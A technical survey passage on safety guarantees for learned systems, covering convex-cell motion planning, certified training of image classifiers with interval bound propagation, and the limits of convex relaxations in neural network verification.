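The result is a mixed-integer program, which combines whole-number variables with continuous ones. Ten pieces with four faces each give 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million. The worst-case solution time grows exponentially with the number of pieces.

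Li and colleagues also offer a version that needs less computation, for systems with a safe fallback, such as a car with automatic emergency braking. It tests mixtures of the proposed action and the fallback, repeatedly halving the range between them to find a safe mixture close to the proposal. This avoids the mixed-integer program but searches only the line between the two actions, so it never tests steering if the proposal is to drive straight on and the fallback is to brake.

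In a simulated car-following test, the full action governor allowed a larger set of states and brought the car to the desired distance sooner than a reference governor, an older safeguard that adjusts the target distance instead of the acceleration. The action governor has this advantage because it can plan a different correction for each future step, while the reference governor assumes a constant one. Keeping alternatives played no part, since a minimum following distance involves no "or".

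The single-region restriction returns when the system's model is inexact. *Robust Action Governor for Uncertain Piecewise Affine Systems with Non-convex Constraints* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to such systems, but its calculation accepts an action only if a single convex cell of the safe set contains every possible next state. Suppose two cells meet at x = 2 and the robot's next position could be anywhere from 1.9 to 2.1. Every possible position is safe, but neither cell contains them all, so the calculation rejects the action. SPICE has a similar restriction over time steps, requiring one region to contain the states at every step even though each state could safely be in a different region. Overlapping cells make both methods less conservative.

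### Optimising over cells and path together

Choosing cells for a whole path involves many more combinations than choosing one for a single step. The direct mixed-integer method divides the path into N pieces and assigns each to one of K cells, which gives K^N possible assignments. Nine pieces and nine cells give 387 million. Some planners therefore narrow the choice beforehand. FASTER, a mixed-integer planner that *STITCHER* (2024) uses for comparison, builds its corridor from one rough path, so its optimiser can't use cells outside that corridor.

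The method in the 2022 paper by Marcucci and colleagues needs fewer variables because it treats the cells as a graph of convex sets. Each cell is a node with its own piece of path, and a link joins any two cells that overlap. The optimiser chooses a route through the graph and the shape of every piece at the same time. It needs a yes-or-no variable for each direction of each link, instead of one for every pairing of a path piece with a cell. In a maze of 2,500 cells, this reduces the number of these variables from 6.25 million to 5,198. The problem is still NP-hard.

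To save time, the planner uses a convex relaxation in which each yes-or-no variable can take any value from 0 to 1. It draws up to ten routes at random, using these values as probabilities, then finds the best path along each route and keeps the best of these. The relaxation doesn't affect safety, because the final path still lies inside the cells. It also gives a lower bound on the quantity being minimized, so the user can see how far the chosen path could be from the best one.

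Marcucci and colleagues tested the planner on a simulated drone in 100 randomly generated buildings. In 95 of them, the objective value of its path was less than 1 per cent above the minimum, and in the worst case it was 2.9 per cent above. The relaxation took a median of 3.7 seconds to solve and a maximum of 31.2 seconds, which is far too slow for a shield that acts many times a second.

Even this planner excludes some safe paths, because a route can visit each cell only once. *Implicit Graph Search for Planning on Graphs of Convex Sets* (2024) describes a robot that starts at high speed close to a neighbouring cell. It can't turn in time, so it has to enter that cell and come back through the one it started in. The paper's planner, IxG*, allows such returns. It builds sequences cell by cell and optimises the path only along the sequences it is exploring.

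When two sequences lead to the same cell, a search like this can't always discard the one with the longer path. The shorter path may enter the cell at a point from which the robot can't reach the goal, as *GCS* (2024) explains, so an ordinary shortest-path search could discard the only sequence that works. A planner that allows for this found a path in 21.9 seconds in a problem with about a billion cells.

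### How much a fixed corridor loses

The table below compares planners on three tests. The nine-box results come from the 2023 paper by Marcucci and colleagues, and the others from *Implicit Graph Search for Planning on Graphs of Convex Sets*. Costs can be compared only within a test.

| Test | Planner | Path cost | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine boxes | Frozen sequence | 1.0001 | 0.017 |
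| Nine boxes | Mixed-integer, 9 pieces | 1.27 | 0.124 |
| Nine boxes | Mixed-integer, 15 pieces | 1.01 | 0.439 |
| Maze | Graph with relaxation | 52.6 | 6.7 |
| Maze | IxG* | 52.8 | 1.3 |
| Small village | Graph with relaxation | 16.1 | 112.9 |
| Small village | IxG* | 8.7 | 1.9 |

In the nine-box test, fixing the sequence of boxes gave an objective value close to the lowest possible, which is 1. The mixed-integer planner could choose any boxes but had to spend the same time on each piece of the path, and that restriction raised the objective value more than fixing the sequence did.

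Both planners succeeded in every maze and village test. In the village, the graph planner's path had nearly twice the objective value of the IxG* path, where lower is better, so considering every cell at once doesn't guarantee a good result when the planner relies on a relaxation and random draws. The frozen-sequence planner took 2.8 seconds in the same village.

*Superfast Configuration-Space Convex Set Computation on GPUs for Online Motion Planning* (Werner, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared a fixed corridor with a graph more directly. The tests used a point moving among 15 round obstacles and a seven-jointed arm reaching past 20 spheres. One planner built a corridor around a single rough path. Another built cells around two rough paths and used a graph to choose among the cells. The graph planner took far longer and found only marginally better paths.

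They also tested a nonlinear optimiser that works directly with the obstacles instead of with cells. Its paths had slightly lower objective values than those from the fixed corridors, but it solved only about 72 per cent of the problems. The fixed corridors solved them all and were about 17 times faster. The optimiser started from the same rough path and improved it locally, so it probably kept to much the same route. If so, the fixed corridors' higher objective values come mostly from cells that leave out usable space beside the path, and little from fixing the order of the cells.

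A drone experiment in *Simultaneous Spatial and Temporal Assignment for Fast UAV Trajectory Optimization* (2022) also suggests that the size of the safe sets matters. Enlarging two cubic sets from 0.6 to 0.9 metres a side lowered the path's objective value by 25 per cent, from 132.5 to 99.2. Enlarging them to 1.2 metres lowered it by only another 4 per cent, because by then the walls of the cubes no longer constrained the drone.

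For vehicles in tight spaces, a fixed corridor can also make a planner fail. *Dynamics-Aware Adaptive Corridors with Feasibility-Perturbed Trust-Region SQP for Certified Nonholonomic Motion Planning* (2026) includes a test of one planner on 820 manoeuvres, with and without rebuilding the corridor each time the planner revised the path. Rebuilding raised the number of successes from 700 to 718, but it increased the median time from 2.4 to 17.2 seconds and made the planner less successful in cluttered scenes.

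Planners can also put their extra effort into choosing a better corridor at the start. *A biconvex method for minimum-time motion planning through sequences of convex sets* (2025) suggests using a graph planner to choose the cells and a fixed-sequence planner to refine the path. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GNN-DIP*, train a neural network to score the openings between cells, and their planner succeeds in 99 to 100 per cent of tests. Because every cell is free of obstacles, a bad score can lengthen the path but can't cause a collision, so the network needs no safety proof of its own.

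## Image classifiers trained with interval bounds

Unlike the network in GNN-DIP, an image classifier needs a safety proof of its own, because people or other machines act directly on its labels. The usual specification requires the label to stay correct when every pixel value changes by up to a small radius, ε. Checking this with interval bounds takes the least computation, but on an ordinary network the bounds are usually far too loose to prove anything. Researchers therefore train networks on which interval bounds are tighter. Training this way lowers accuracy, whereas in a shield the conservative approximation blocks actions.

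### Passing intervals through a network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) applies interval arithmetic to every number in the network, from the pixels to the final scores. It is convenient to write each interval as a centre μ and a radius r. For a pixel, the centre is its actual value and the radius is ε. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W and adds a fixed vector b, which changes the intervals as follows:

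new centre = Wμ + b

new radius = |W| r

Here |W| is W with each entry replaced by its absolute value. The layer transforms the centres as it would an ordinary image, but the contributions of the radii add without cancelling because IBP lets every input take its worst value at once. A ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so IBP applies it to both ends of the interval. For example, the interval from −2 to 3 becomes 0 to 3.

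Suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.2, and ε is 0.1. The network has two hidden neurons, p = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and q = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Its output is the margin m = p − q − 0.1, the correct label's score minus the other label's score. The network classifies the image correctly when m is above zero.

| Quantity | Centre | Radius | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 to 1.0 |
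| q | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| m | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 to 0.7 |

IBP's lower bound on m is negative, so IBP can't prove that the label is safe. But x₁ is always larger than x₂ here, so p − q equals 2x₂ and the true margin lies between 0.1 and 0.5. IBP gives a false alarm because, as with x − x, it doesn't record that p and q depend on the same pixels. These errors compound in deeper networks, and *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) describes the error as growing exponentially with the number of layers.

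### Turning the bound into a training loss

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a number called the loss. With two labels, the usual loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which shrinks as the margin m grows. With more labels, the sum inside the logarithm has one such exponential for each wrong label.

Ordinary training uses the margin on the unaltered image, which in the example is 0.3 and gives a loss of 0.55. To make a network resist small changes, training should instead minimise the loss at the worst permitted image, where the margin is 0.1 and the loss is 0.64. Finding that image exactly is as hard as exact verification, so there are two common ways to estimate the worst-case loss.

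Adversarial training searches for an image within the permitted range that has a high loss. Its standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly moves the pixels in the direction that raises the loss and pulls them back whenever they leave that range. The search may miss the worst image, so the resulting loss can be too low. The original form of certified training instead puts the lowest margin from IBP into the loss formula. In the example, that margin is −0.1, which gives a loss of 0.74. The loss computed this way can be higher than the true worst-case loss but never lower.

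Certified training can lower its loss by raising the centre of the margin interval or shrinking its radius. One way to shrink the radius is to replace p and q with a single neuron, s = ReLU(x₂), and set m = 2s − 0.1. IBP then gives the exact margin range, 0.1 to 0.5, which proves the label safe.

The simpler network gives the same margin as the original for every permitted version of this image, but the two differ on images where x₂ is larger than x₁. There the original margin is x₁ + x₂ − 0.1, while the new one is still 2x₂ − 0.1. If the task depends on that difference, the simpler network will make mistakes that the original avoided. IBP training favours networks in which a pixel doesn't reach the output by several routes with opposite effects, but some useful functions need such routes.

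To measure this effect, Mao and colleagues replace each ReLU with a straight line, then divide the smallest correct radius by the radius from IBP. The original network in the example scores 0.2/0.4, or 0.5, and the simpler one scores 1. Networks trained to resist larger changes scored much higher. At small radii, the networks with the highest certified accuracy scored close to zero, so training a network to suit intervals too well is counterproductive at those radii.

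IBP training also makes many neurons inactive. An inactive neuron outputs zero for every permitted image, so it adds nothing to the radius, but it is hard to reactivate if it would be useful later in training. Inactive neurons aren't always harmful. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Mao and colleagues found that at a radius of 0.1, two newer methods left fewer neurons active than plain IBP but produced more accurate networks.

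### Where the accuracy goes

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduced AD-CERT, which combines adversarial training with interval bounds. It compared each AD-CERT network with an adversarially trained network of the same seven-layer design. Mao and colleagues give the accuracy of that design after ordinary training. Together, these results show how much accuracy is lost between ordinary and adversarial training, and how much between adversarial training and AD-CERT.

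CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and lorries, and TinyImageNet contains larger ones in 200 classes. At a radius of 8/255, each colour value may change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. All the results below are percentages. Accuracy under attack is the share of images that the network still labels correctly after a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack.

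| Measure | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy, ordinary training | 91.27 | 91.27 | 47.96 |
| Standard accuracy, adversarial training | 88.67 | 73.55 | 46.78 |
| Standard accuracy, AD-CERT | 79.21 | 53.69 | 40.06 |
| Accuracy under attack, adversarial training | 72.41 | 41.99 | 33.16 |
| Accuracy under attack, AD-CERT | 68.39 | 36.69 | 31.14 |
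| Certified accuracy, AD-CERT | 65.08 | 35.84 | 28.19 |

At 8/255, standard accuracy is 17.7 percentage points lower with adversarial training than with ordinary training, and another 19.9 points lower with AD-CERT. The first drop is roughly the accuracy lost to the intended rule, that labels should survive small changes to the image. The second is roughly the accuracy lost to approximation, since AD-CERT adds only the requirement that a computer can prove the labels survive. In the other two columns, the intended rule lowers accuracy by only 2.6 and 1.2 points, and most of the loss comes from the need for proof, at 9.5 and 6.7 points.

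At 8/255, how much of the lost standard accuracy is due to the intended rule and how much to the need for proof depends on which adversarially trained network one uses. Melis and colleagues tried four, with standard accuracies from 73.55 to 78.95 per cent, and all four led to AD-CERT networks with standard accuracies between 53 and 54 per cent. With the most accurate of the four, the intended rule would account for 12.3 points of the loss and the need for proof for 25.5.

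The accuracy lost by requiring proof looks much smaller when only images labelled correctly despite interference are counted. At 8/255, the adversarially trained network can be robust on at most 41.99 per cent of images, because attacks succeeded or the label was already wrong on the rest. AD-CERT is provably robust on 35.84 per cent, so the loss is at most 6.2 points. The large fall in standard accuracy therefore comes mostly from images that the adversarially trained network labels correctly only when they are unaltered.

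This pattern did not hold when De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, made a similar comparison on a reduced version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes. Certified training lowered standard accuracy from 40.30 to 28.17 per cent and accuracy under attack from 25.34 to 17.87 per cent. Both fell by about 30 per cent of their starting value.

Very few images remain undecided after an AD-CERT network is trained. At 8/255, the gap between its accuracy under attack and its certified accuracy is 0.85 points, so false alarms affect at most 0.85 per cent of all images. The largest gap in the table is 3.3 points. A low number of false alarms is therefore poor evidence that the approximation did little harm, because training the network to avoid them may have reduced its accuracy.

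### Why not prove the more accurate network safe?

An adversarially trained network might satisfy the specification on many images, but existing verifiers can rarely prove it. For each benchmark, Melis and colleagues cite the same test, in which the verifier had 1,000 seconds per image and proved none of ten images safe. They therefore list these networks' certified accuracy as approximately zero.

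Ten images are a small sample, however. De Palma tested a verifier on similar adversarially trained networks, using 500 images per benchmark and allowing up to 600 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10, it certified 1.2 per cent of images at 2/255 and none at 8/255. On TinyImageNet, it certified 17.4 per cent. A verifier that can certify 17.4 per cent of images has about a 15 per cent chance of certifying none in a random sample of ten. "Approximately zero" is therefore well supported for CIFAR-10 but may be much too low for TinyImageNet.

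### Tighter bounds can train worse networks

Although loose bounds reduce accuracy, training with tighter ones does not always improve it. CROWN-IBP, which Mao and colleagues also tested, uses intervals inside the network but bounds the final scores with a tighter convex relaxation that encloses each ReLU between sloping lines. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, its networks had a certified accuracy of 32.59 per cent, compared with 35.28 per cent for plain IBP, and the two methods had almost equal standard accuracy.

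Jovanović and colleagues studied this pattern in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2022). Their explanation, as summarised by Mao and colleagues, is that tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and more sensitive to small changes in the weights. Training lowers the loss by following its slope in small steps, so it works poorly when a small step can make the loss jump.

The bounds from a linear relaxation can jump when it switches from one line to another. Suppose the input x to a ReLU lies between −1 and some value u. One common relaxation uses the line y = 0 as its lower bound when u is below 1 and the line y = x when u is above 1, because this keeps the area between the upper and lower bounds small. If a tiny change in the weights moves u from 0.99 to 1.01, the lower bound at x = −1 drops from 0 to −1. Interval bounds, by contrast, change continuously with the weights.

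The paradox has exceptions. In the same tests, CROWN-IBP had higher certified accuracy than plain IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 (57.11 against 55.99 per cent) and on TinyImageNet (22.14 against 19.82 per cent). Other researchers have tried to smooth the loss so that training can benefit from tighter bounds, and theorems about what relaxations can express give some reason to expect a benefit. But Mao and colleagues conclude that intervals, the least precise option, are still the most effective for training.

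### Dropping soundness in training and restoring it afterwards

The most successful recent methods may underestimate the worst-case loss during training. This makes them unsound at that stage, meaning that a low loss no longer guarantees safety.

SABR uses an attack to find an image that the network handles badly, then applies IBP only to a small box near that image, inside the permitted range. In the two-pixel example, suppose the small box has a quarter of the full radius, or 0.025. The attack lowers x₂ to 0.1, and SABR centres the box at x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.125 to keep it within the permitted range. IBP then gives a margin from 0.05 to 0.25. The lower bound of 0.05 is much closer to the true minimum of 0.1 than the −0.1 from the full range. But if the attack had missed the worst image, the small box might have missed it too.

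MTL-IBP calculates both the adversarial loss and the full IBP loss and takes a weighted average:

loss = (1 − α) · adversarial loss + α · IBP loss

With α at 0.5, the loss in the example is halfway between 0.64 and 0.74. AD-CERT uses the same average but replaces the adversarial loss with a measure of how much the new network's probabilities for an attacked image differ from those an already adversarially trained network gives the unaltered image. Melis and colleagues set α to 0.5 at 8/255, but to 0.01 at 2/255 and 0.005 on TinyImageNet. As they lowered α on TinyImageNet, standard accuracy rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then collapsed because the verifier could no longer verify the resulting networks.

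The following table shows standard accuracy and then certified accuracy for each method, as Melis and colleagues report them.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |
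| SortNet | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.84 / 40.39 | 25.69 / 18.18 |

At the two smaller radii, dropping soundness during training improved both kinds of accuracy by a wide margin. The guarantees still hold because they come from a sound verifier that checks each test image after training, and only the images that pass count towards certified accuracy. Melis and colleagues' verifier tries IBP first, then tighter relaxations, and finally branch and bound, an exact method that divides a hard problem into easier cases. When the robot shields Sparkd and RAMPS loosened their rule, the guarantee itself covered fewer future steps. Here, if a training method loosens too much, the verifier can't certify the resulting network, and the failure is visible in the certified accuracy.

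Training and certification can take a lot of computing time. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, training the AD-CERT network took about 7 hours and certifying it took about 73. The certificates cover only the images checked, so each new image needs its own check. With IBP alone, this takes roughly twice as long as labelling the image, but with branch and bound it can take minutes, which is too slow for many uses.

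SortNet reduces the loss of accuracy without using intervals. Its design ensures that no score can change by more than the largest change to any pixel value. If every value changes by at most 8/255, a label is therefore safe whenever its score leads the others by more than 16/255. At 8/255, SortNet's certified accuracy of 40.39 per cent is close to the 41.99 per cent that the adversarially trained network achieves under attack. Much of the 6.2-point gap at this radius therefore comes from the type of network and its training rather than from the need for proof. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at this radius. But SortNet does worse than AD-CERT at the smaller radii, and its standard accuracy at 8/255 is only 54.84 per cent.

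### Comparing whole trade-off curves

Each of these methods has settings that trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy. If one setting gives 80 per cent standard accuracy and 63 per cent certified accuracy, and another gives 76 and 65, neither is better on both measures. A comparison of two methods can therefore depend on which settings the researchers chose.

In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) compared four methods over their whole range of useful settings. For each method and benchmark, they used an automatic search to train 300 networks. They kept the networks that no other network from the same method beat on both measures, and certified a selection of them with an exact verifier. The resulting curve shows the best certified accuracy available at each level of standard accuracy.

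Many of the published settings were poor. At 2/255, the search raised the standard accuracy of CROWN-IBP by nearly 6 points over the best earlier results. On TinyImageNet, it raised both standard and certified accuracy for MTL-IBP by about 2 points. At these two radii, SABR was generally best for high standard accuracy and MTL-IBP for the most certificates. Part of the accuracy loss in earlier papers therefore came from careless tuning, which takes only computing time to fix.

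At 8/255, there was much less to gain. All four methods contributed points to the combined curve, and plain IBP and CROWN-IBP were the best choices at the higher standard accuracies. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled. The table of methods supports this, since certified accuracy at 8/255 rose by only 0.56 points from IBP to AD-CERT. Training runs can vary by that much at random. Melis and colleagues' three runs of MTL-IBP averaged 35.05 per cent, with a spread of 0.90 points either way.

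Researchers in this field commonly choose their settings using the same test images on which they report accuracy, a questionable practice because it favours settings that happen to suit those images. Kaulen and colleagues did this in their main comparison so that their results could be compared with earlier ones. They then repeated the search on CIFAR-10, using a fifth of the training images to choose the settings and the test images only for the final result. Every new curve was worse than the corresponding old one. If the networks also trained without the held-out fifth, the smaller training set may explain part of the difference.

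Mao and colleagues tuned their methods on test images, and De Palma acknowledges doing the same. The published accuracies of certified networks are therefore probably too high, and the true loss of accuracy larger. AD-CERT's results probably also have some of this bias, since Melis and colleagues chose the adversarially trained network for 8/255 after seeing which one led to the best result.

### What a certificate against small pixel changes is worth

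Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certificates of this kind may provide "more security theater than actual security". A certificate guarantees that the label stays the same near a given image, but the label may be wrong. A classifier that gave every image the same label would receive a certificate for every one. An image that an attacker has already altered can also receive one, so a certificate doesn't distinguish clean images from tampered ones.

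Certified accuracy avoids part of this problem because it counts only correct labels. A classifier that labelled every image "cat" would have a certified accuracy of 10 per cent on CIFAR-10, where each class makes up a tenth of the test images. But calculating certified accuracy requires the correct labels, which the operator of a working system doesn't have.

A certificate still gives such an operator some information. Suppose an image arrives with a certificate for 8/255. If an attacker changed each pixel value by at most 8, the original image lies inside the certified range, so the network gives it the same label. That label may be wrong, but the attack did not change it. If the attacker made larger changes, the attack could have changed the label and the altered image could still be certified.

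The more serious part of the objection is that attackers may well make larger changes. A certificate for 8/255 covers a change of 8 to all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image at once, but not a change of 9 to a single one. Cullen and colleagues point out that such certificates are also unlikely to cover rotating or shifting the image. An attacker who sees a certificate can even use it to rule out changes that won't work, so Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to trusted users.

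Cullen and colleagues consider the objection that partial protection is better than none, and that the technical users of these methods understand the limits. They accept that partial protection has value, but argue that the word "guarantee" encourages people to expect more than the mathematics provides and to neglect other defences. They support this prediction about behaviour with an analogy to privacy guarantees used as advertising, but not with a study of people who use certified classifiers.

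Their objection also leaves out the accuracy that a certified network loses, which affects every user even if no one attacks. At 8/255, the AD-CERT network mislabels 46 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, compared with 9 per cent for the same design after ordinary training. An operator who expects few attacks, or attacks the proof does not cover, has good reason to choose the ordinary network. Cullen and colleagues describe certification research as still far from practical deployment, so there is little evidence yet of how operators would choose.

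## Convex relaxations in the verification of finished neural networks

Certified training adapts a network to the verifier, but a finished network has to be verified as it is. An operator who requires proof can't rely on the network for inputs that raise false alarms. If the specification has to hold for every input, a single false alarm can keep the whole network out of service.

Interval bounds are usually too loose for this job, so most verifiers use tighter convex relaxations.

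### The triangle relaxation

The graph of a ReLU is a bent line, flat at zero for negative inputs and rising with slope 1 for positive ones. Suppose the input x lies between l, which is negative, and u, which is positive. The smallest convex set that contains this part of the graph is a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The output y lies inside it when

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

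If l and u have the same sign, the ReLU is stable, meaning that it is active for every permitted input or inactive for every one. Its graph between l and u is then a straight line, so the relaxation loses no precision. All the loss comes from unstable ReLUs, whose inputs can have either sign.

The rest of the network consists of weighted sums, which are already linear. Replacing each unstable ReLU with a triangle therefore turns the whole network into a list of linear inequalities, and standard software can find the highest output that satisfies them. The verifier must first compute l and u for every ReLU. It does this layer by layer, so a loose bound in an early layer makes the later triangles larger.

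Faster verifiers such as CROWN keep only one of the two lower lines for each ReLU, then substitute the lines layer by layer from the output back to the input. This avoids the optimisation software, but the bounds are never tighter than those from the full triangles.

### Two neurons that cancel

A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show the loss. The input x lies between −1 and 1, the neurons are p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(x), and the output is p − q. The neurons are always equal, so the true output is always 0. The specification requires an output of at most 0.2.

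With intervals, p and q each lie between 0 and 1, so the bounds on the output are −1 and 1. The triangle gives tighter bounds because it links each neuron to x. Its upper line, y = (x + 1)/2, is farthest from the true graph at x = 0, where each neuron may take any value from 0 to 0.5. The verifier relaxes the neurons separately, so it must allow p = 0.5 and q = 0 at the same time. The bounds are therefore −0.5 and 0.5, which still don't prove that the output is at most 0.2.

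The relaxation couldn't settle this problem as a single case, but splitting it at x = 0 solves it. When x is negative or zero, both neurons are inactive and the output is 0 − 0. When x is positive or zero, both are active and the output is x − x, which the verifier can simplify to 0 because the two terms are the same linear expression.

### The convex relaxation barrier

In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed that a large class of fast verifiers that had seemed to work in different ways fit a single framework. All of them relax each ReLU separately, so none can give a tighter bound than the full triangle relaxation. Salman and colleagues proved that the same limit holds for the verifiers in this class that solve the dual problem, which assigns a penalty to violating each constraint and searches for the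 penalties that give the tightest bound.

The proof did not show how close the fast verifiers already were to the limit. If they were far from it, a better algorithm of the same kind might have removed most false alarms. To measure the gap, Salman and colleagues solved the full triangle relaxation, with separate optimisation problems for the bounds on each ReLU. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 machines and took more than 22 years of processor time.

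The table below shows some of their results on handwritten digits, for networks with only 200 ReLUs. The radius is on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and all other figures are percentages of the test images. An image counts as unsafe if the network mislabels it or if some permitted change makes the label wrong. The exact solver often reached its limit of one hour per image, so some results are ranges. The last column gives the share of false alarms, which is the result for the full triangle minus the result for the exact solver.

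| Training and radius | Unsafe (exact solver) | Not proved safe (fast relaxation) | Not proved safe (full triangle) | False alarms (full triangle) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.02 | 10.16 to 13.48 | 35.11 | 26.41 | 12.93 to 16.25 |
| Adversarial, 0.03 | 4.18 to 5.78 | 13.40 | 10.04 | 4.26 to 5.86 |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 16.25 to 34.37 | 71.34 | 61.59 | 27.22 to 45.34 |
| With a relaxation, 0.1 | 14.45 | 18.32 | 17.24 | 2.79 |

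The full triangle relaxation proved more images safe than the fast one on every network, but a large gap remained on networks with ordinary or adversarial training. For the adversarially trained network at a radius of 0.1, at least 27 per cent of all test images were false alarms. The network trained with a relaxation had far fewer, and its standard accuracy was only slightly lower than the adversarially trained network's (95.91 per cent against 96.67 per cent). However, classifying handwritten digits is an easy task, and certified training lowers accuracy much more on photographs.

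Salman and colleagues also compared the largest radius that each method could certify with the smallest radius at which an attack succeeded. On digits, the attack radius was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius for networks with ordinary or adversarial training. The comparison used only ten images per dataset, and the largest safe radius could lie anywhere between the two.

The evidence for the barrier is a theorem about one class of methods, along with measurements on small networks. The barrier doesn't apply to verifiers that relax several neurons together or split the problem into cases. Salman and colleagues point out that it also need not limit certified training, which can succeed even with the looser interval bounds.

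### Looking at each input separately

One way past the barrier still relaxes one neuron at a time but uses more information about it. A neuron usually adds up many inputs before applying the ReLU, and the triangle depends only on their sum. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) introduced a relaxation that also uses the range of each input.

For a neuron y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) whose inputs both lie between −1 and 1, the sum lies between −2 and 2, so the triangle's upper limit on y is 1 plus the average of the inputs. The newer relaxation's upper limit is 1 plus the smaller input. If x₁ is 1 and x₂ is −1, the true output and the newer relaxation's upper limit are both 0, but the triangle's upper limit is 1. In the worst case, the difference between the two limits grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

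The newer relaxation needs only two upper inequalities in this example, but a neuron with 20 inputs can need more than 1.8 million. To avoid listing them all, the verifier solves the problem with a few, adds one of the others if the solution violates it, and solves again. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues proved that finding a violated inequality takes time proportional to the number of inputs. In their experiments, even a fast version of the method proved more images safe than the full triangle relaxation did.

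The improvement doesn't help with the two neurons that cancel. Each has only one input, so the newer relaxation is the same triangle as before.

### Functions that no network makes easy

A false alarm might be due to the particular network rather than the function it computes, since many networks can compute the same function. In the two-neuron example, a network that always outputs 0 would compute the same function and be trivial to verify. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, studied which functions have at least one network that a given relaxation can bound exactly. They considered functions made of straight or flat pieces, the kind that ReLU networks compute.

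Tighter relaxations can give exact bounds for more functions of one input. Every such function that only rises or only falls has a network that intervals can bound exactly, but |x| has none. The triangle relaxation can also exactly bound at least one network for each convex function of one input, including |x|.

With two inputs, the triangle relaxation can give inexact bounds even for a function as simple as the larger of x and y. The usual network for this function computes y + ReLU(x − y). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, then x − y lies between −1 and 1, and the triangle's upper bound on the ReLU is (x − y + 1)/2. The upper bound on the output is therefore (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 although the true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues proved that for any finite ReLU network that computes this function, the triangle gives inexact bounds on at least some ranges of inputs. The exact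 maximum is easy to find by hand, because the function never falls as either input rises and so is largest where both inputs are highest.

This result rules out exact bounds but still allows close ones. Baader and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that any continuous function can be approximated by a ReLU network on which even intervals give bounds arbitrarily close to the exact ones. Such a network may be hard to construct, and nothing in ordinary training favors it.

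### Relaxing a whole layer at once

A verifier can also relax several neurons together. In the two-neuron example, p equals q at every possible point, so they are also equal throughout the smallest convex set containing those points. The joint relaxation therefore gives the exact output, 0. It can also give the exact maximum for the larger of two numbers. Researchers might hope that relaxing enough neurons together would eliminate false alarms.

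Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, proved that it doesn't, in a paper that the International Conference on Learning Representations published in 2026. They considered the tightest possible relaxation of each whole layer and gave a small network on which it fails. The inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and the first layer computes

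u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

The possible pairs (u₁, u₂) fill a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two thin spikes that extend along the axes to (2, 0) and (0, 2). Later layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 on all these pairs. But the point (1, 1) lies halfway between the tips of the spikes, so every convex set that contains the spikes also contains this point, where the output is 0. A verifier that relaxes one layer at a time therefore can't prove that the output is at least 0.5, although the true output is always at least 1.

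Multiplying the output by a large number makes the error arbitrarily large. Relaxing several neighbouring layers together doesn't remove the problem. For any fixed share of the layers short of all of them, Mao and colleagues can keep the two halves of the network apart by inserting enough layers that pass their values on unchanged. Relaxing the entire network at once would give exact bounds, but Tjandraatmadja and colleagues note that finding the tightest such relaxation is no easier than the original problem. The theorem shows that bad networks exist for every such relaxation short of the whole network, but not how often engineers will meet one.

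Mao and colleagues describe two ways to recover exact bounds. In the first, the verifier adds extra ReLUs that leave the network's outputs unchanged but exclude values that the relaxation allows and the network can't produce. Building these ReLUs requires the exact highest and lowest outputs, which are the bounds the verifier is trying to find. The construction does prove that every function a ReLU network can compute can be represented by some network that a whole-layer relaxation bounds exactly, a guarantee the triangle relaxation lacks.

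The second way is to divide the permitted inputs into convex pieces that stay convex through every layer. The relaxation is then exact on each piece, and the verifier combines the results. This is practical, and most leading verifiers already do something similar.

### Buying precision with computing time

Branch and bound starts with a relaxation of the whole problem. If the bounds prove the specification, the verifier stops. Otherwise it picks an unstable ReLU and divides the problem into one case where the ReLU is active and one where it is inactive. It then computes new bounds for each case, which are usually tighter because the triangle for that ReLU has become a straight line. If it still can't prove a case, it divides that case again. The process ends when the verifier has proved every case or found an input that violates the specification.

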